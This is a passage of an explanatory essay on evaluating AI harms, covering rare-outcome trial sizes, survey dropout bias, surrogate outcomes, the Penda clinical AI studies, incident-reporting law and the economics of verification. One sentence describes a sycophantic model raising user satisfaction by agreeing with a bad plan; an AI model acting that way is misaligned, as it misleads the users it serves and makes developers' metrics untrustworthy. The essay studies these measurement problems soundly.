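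Trials of rare outcomes need far more patients. The later Penda trial was large enough to detect a fall in treatment failure from 2% to 1%. To detect a fall to 1.5%, closer to the effect it estimated, it would have needed about 32,000 patients. That figure includes the 50% the planners added because patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results. Only 0.3% to 0.4% of patients were hospitalized or died, and simulations suggested that detecting a modest difference in that rate would take more than 100,000 patients.

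Finding no cases of harm in a sample of users does not rule out a rate that would harm many people in a large service. If a harm affects a fraction p of users, the chance of finding no cases among 10,000 of them is (1 − p)^10,000. This is about 5% when p is 3 in 10,000, so finding no cases is still compatible with that rate at the usual 95% confidence level. In a service with 100 million users, that rate would harm 30,000 people. In general, finding no cases among n people is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3/n at the same confidence level.

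The rule works only if the researchers would recognize every case. Penda's own staff once rated 99 outputs from an earlier version of AI Consult and found none harmful, which by this rule would put the true rate below about 3%. But in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), a panel of doctors reviewed 1,469 visits with that version and found potentially harmful advice in 115 of them (7.8%). At that rate, 99 harmless outputs in a row would be very unlikely, so the two groups of reviewers probably had different standards. Clinicians had at least partly followed the potentially harmful advice in 67 of the 115 cases, although follow-up reviews found no injured patients.

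### Who answers the phone

Follow-up is biased when the people who drop out fared differently from those who stay. Suppose 1,000 people use a chatbot and 1,000 don't, and 100 of the users and 50 of the non-users are harmed. Harmed users have a 20% chance of answering a later survey, perhaps because they want nothing more to do with the company, and everyone else has a 40% chance.

| | Chatbot | No chatbot |
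|---|---|---|
| Actually harmed | 100 of 1,000 (10%) | 50 of 1,000 (5%) |
| Answered the survey | 380 | 400 |
| Harmed, among those who answered | 20 (5.3%) | 20 (5.0%) |

The chatbot doubled the harm, but the survey shows almost no difference. Few people would worry about response rates of 38% and 40%. The rates in the first Penda study were even closer, at about 38.5% in each group. This similarity is somewhat reassuring, but it doesn't show that the same kinds of patients answered in both groups, and Korom and colleagues treat those results as exploratory.

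Losing touch with even a few patients matters when the outcome is rare. In the later trial, researchers lost touch with only 90 patients, 61 in the group with AI and 29 in the group without it. If treatment had failed for all 61 and none of the 29, the failure rates would have been 3.4% with AI and 2.0% without. In the opposite case, they would have been 2.1% with AI and 2.6% without. Both extremes are very unlikely, but researchers can easily report them so that readers can see how much the result depends on the missing patients. Researchers can also look for missing patients in hospital records, if the patients agreed to this beforehand.

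### Early signs that point the wrong way

Later outcomes take time to measure, so researchers often use a surrogate outcome, an early measurement used in place of a later one. Errors on Penda's charts are a surrogate for patients' health, and a user's thumbs-up is a surrogate for whether advice helped.

The best-known warning about surrogates comes from heart medicine. Heart attack survivors with many irregular extra beats were more likely to die, so in the 1980s doctors commonly prescribed drugs that suppressed those beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether this saved lives. Its researchers first confirmed that a drug suppressed a patient's extra beats, then randomly assigned the patient to the drug or a placebo. In 1991, Echt and colleagues reported the results for two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide. After an average of ten months, 63 of 755 patients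 on the drugs had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of 743 on the placebo (3.5%).

The extra beats predicted death in untreated patients. But the drugs also affected the heart in ways that a count of extra beats couldn't show, probably including triggering more dangerous rhythms. A surrogate is reliable only if it captures every important effect of the treatment on the final outcome. Even a strong correlation between the surrogate and the outcome doesn't establish this.

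Users' sense of being understood could mislead a developer in the same way, because a sycophantic model can raise it by agreeing with a bad plan. To find out whether a surrogate predicts the later outcome, researchers need trials that measure both, ideally for several versions of a model. If versions that improve the surrogate reliably improve the outcome, developers have some reason to use the surrogate for the next version. A very different training method could still make it a poor predictor.

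### Registries and reports of single cases

Norway's colonoscopy registry could track doctors for years because clinics record the same outcomes for every examination. Chatbot conversations have no standard outcome to record, so companies have no equivalent registry.

Incident reports are cheaper, but they depend on someone noticing a problem. Penda's staff can report any safety concern, and they filed 12 reports during the first study, or about 0.3 per 1,000 visits. In the later trial, where callers contacted every patient they could, 33 patients were hospitalized or died, or about 3.4 per 1,000. The two figures measure different things, since an illness can put someone in hospital despite perfect care. Still, a gap that large suggests voluntary reports would miss many serious outcomes.

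A report can explain a single case in detail. Penda ran AI Consult silently for clinicians who didn't have access to it, so it could look up what the tool would have shown them. One young adult who came in with chest pain later died, and the tool had produced several red alerts for that visit that nobody saw. The alerts could plausibly have helped, but one case can't show how often alerts would help.

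### Legal duties to report

The European Union's AI Act makes some of this monitoring compulsory. Article 72 requires providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to track how those systems perform in use. Article 73 requires them to report serious incidents to national authorities. According to *How to report serious AI incidents*, the law firm OlarteMoure's summary of draft guidance, such incidents include deaths, serious damage to health, violations of fundamental rights, and serious damage to property or the environment.

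When the European Commission published *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025), the duty to report serious incidents was due to start in August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) has since postponed the obligations for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 for standalone systems and August 2, 2028 for AI built into products, according to Data Protection Report (2026). The Act's amended timetable, *Article 113*, postpones the sections that determine which systems are high-risk. Articles 72 and 73 are in a different chapter, but they apply only to high-risk systems, so they probably have little practical force until those dates.

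Providers of general-purpose models that the EU AI Act classes as having systemic risk, a category meant for the most capable models, already have a separate duty. Since August 2025, they have had to track serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" (the Act, quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). The Commission has said that a report isn't an admission of wrongdoing, which should make companies less reluctant to file one.

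California has a narrower rule for companion chatbots. Senate Bill 243, as signed in October 2025, requires operators to report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, starting on July 1, 2027. They must state how many times they referred users to crisis services and describe their procedures for responding to suicidal thoughts, without identifying anyone. The number of referrals will be hard to interpret because it could rise if more users are in crisis or if the software gets better at recognizing them. It also doesn't show whether anyone contacted the crisis services.

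Neither law is likely to reveal harm that is small or spread across many people. Being a fifth of a standard deviation less satisfied with one's friends, for example, doesn't count as an incident. Discrimination in hiring can violate a fundamental right, but the provider would usually have nothing to report without a paired audit.

### Who pays for checking

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) uses an economic model to explain why so much AI work may go unchecked. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, loosely means AI that can do most intellectual work.) In the model, the cost of automating a task keeps falling as computing improves, but the cost of verifying the result falls much less because it depends on human time and waiting for feedback. The paper uses the term "verifiable share" for the part of AI's work that people can afford to check.

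Suppose the law firm has 40 hours a week to review memos and each review takes 15 minutes. It can then review 160 memos a week. If the model writes 200 memos a week, the firm can check 80% of them. If it writes 2,000, the firm can check only 8%, even though the memos are no worse than before.

Catalini and colleagues argue that companies will often deploy unverified work because they keep the gains while other people bear much of the risk. Suppose a follow-up study would cost a chatbot company $300,000 and prevent $1 million of harm to users, but the company would pay for only $100,000 of that harm. The study would bring society a net benefit of $700,000 but cost the company a net $200,000, so the company has a financial reason not to run it.

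Making the company liable for the whole $1 million would reverse that decision. Catalini and colleagues recommend such liability rules, along with public support for verification. Liability works best when a victim can prove what happened, so it would do little about the drop in social satisfaction, which no single user could trace to the chatbot. The case for public funding is strongest there.

Using AI as the checker would be much cheaper, but Catalini and colleagues warn that it can create false confidence if both systems miss the same errors. The first Penda study gives this worry some support. When GPT-4.1 graded the charts, it agreed with the doctors at least as well as they agreed with one another, but it found a 21.5% reduction in treatment errors, while the doctors found 12.7%. Korom and colleagues point out that clinicians had been writing notes for a language model to assess, which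 may have led another model to grade their charts more favorably.

The model is theoretical, and its more pessimistic predictions assume that human checking stays slow. AI has already greatly reduced the work needed for some formal proofs, but checking was slow in the Penda trial. AI Consult cost about four cents per patient, or roughly $190 for the trial's whole AI group. Finding out whether it helped took two rounds of calls to more than 9,000 people and a panel of six doctors. The team decided not to extend the trial after learning how many patients it would need to study hospitalizations and deaths.
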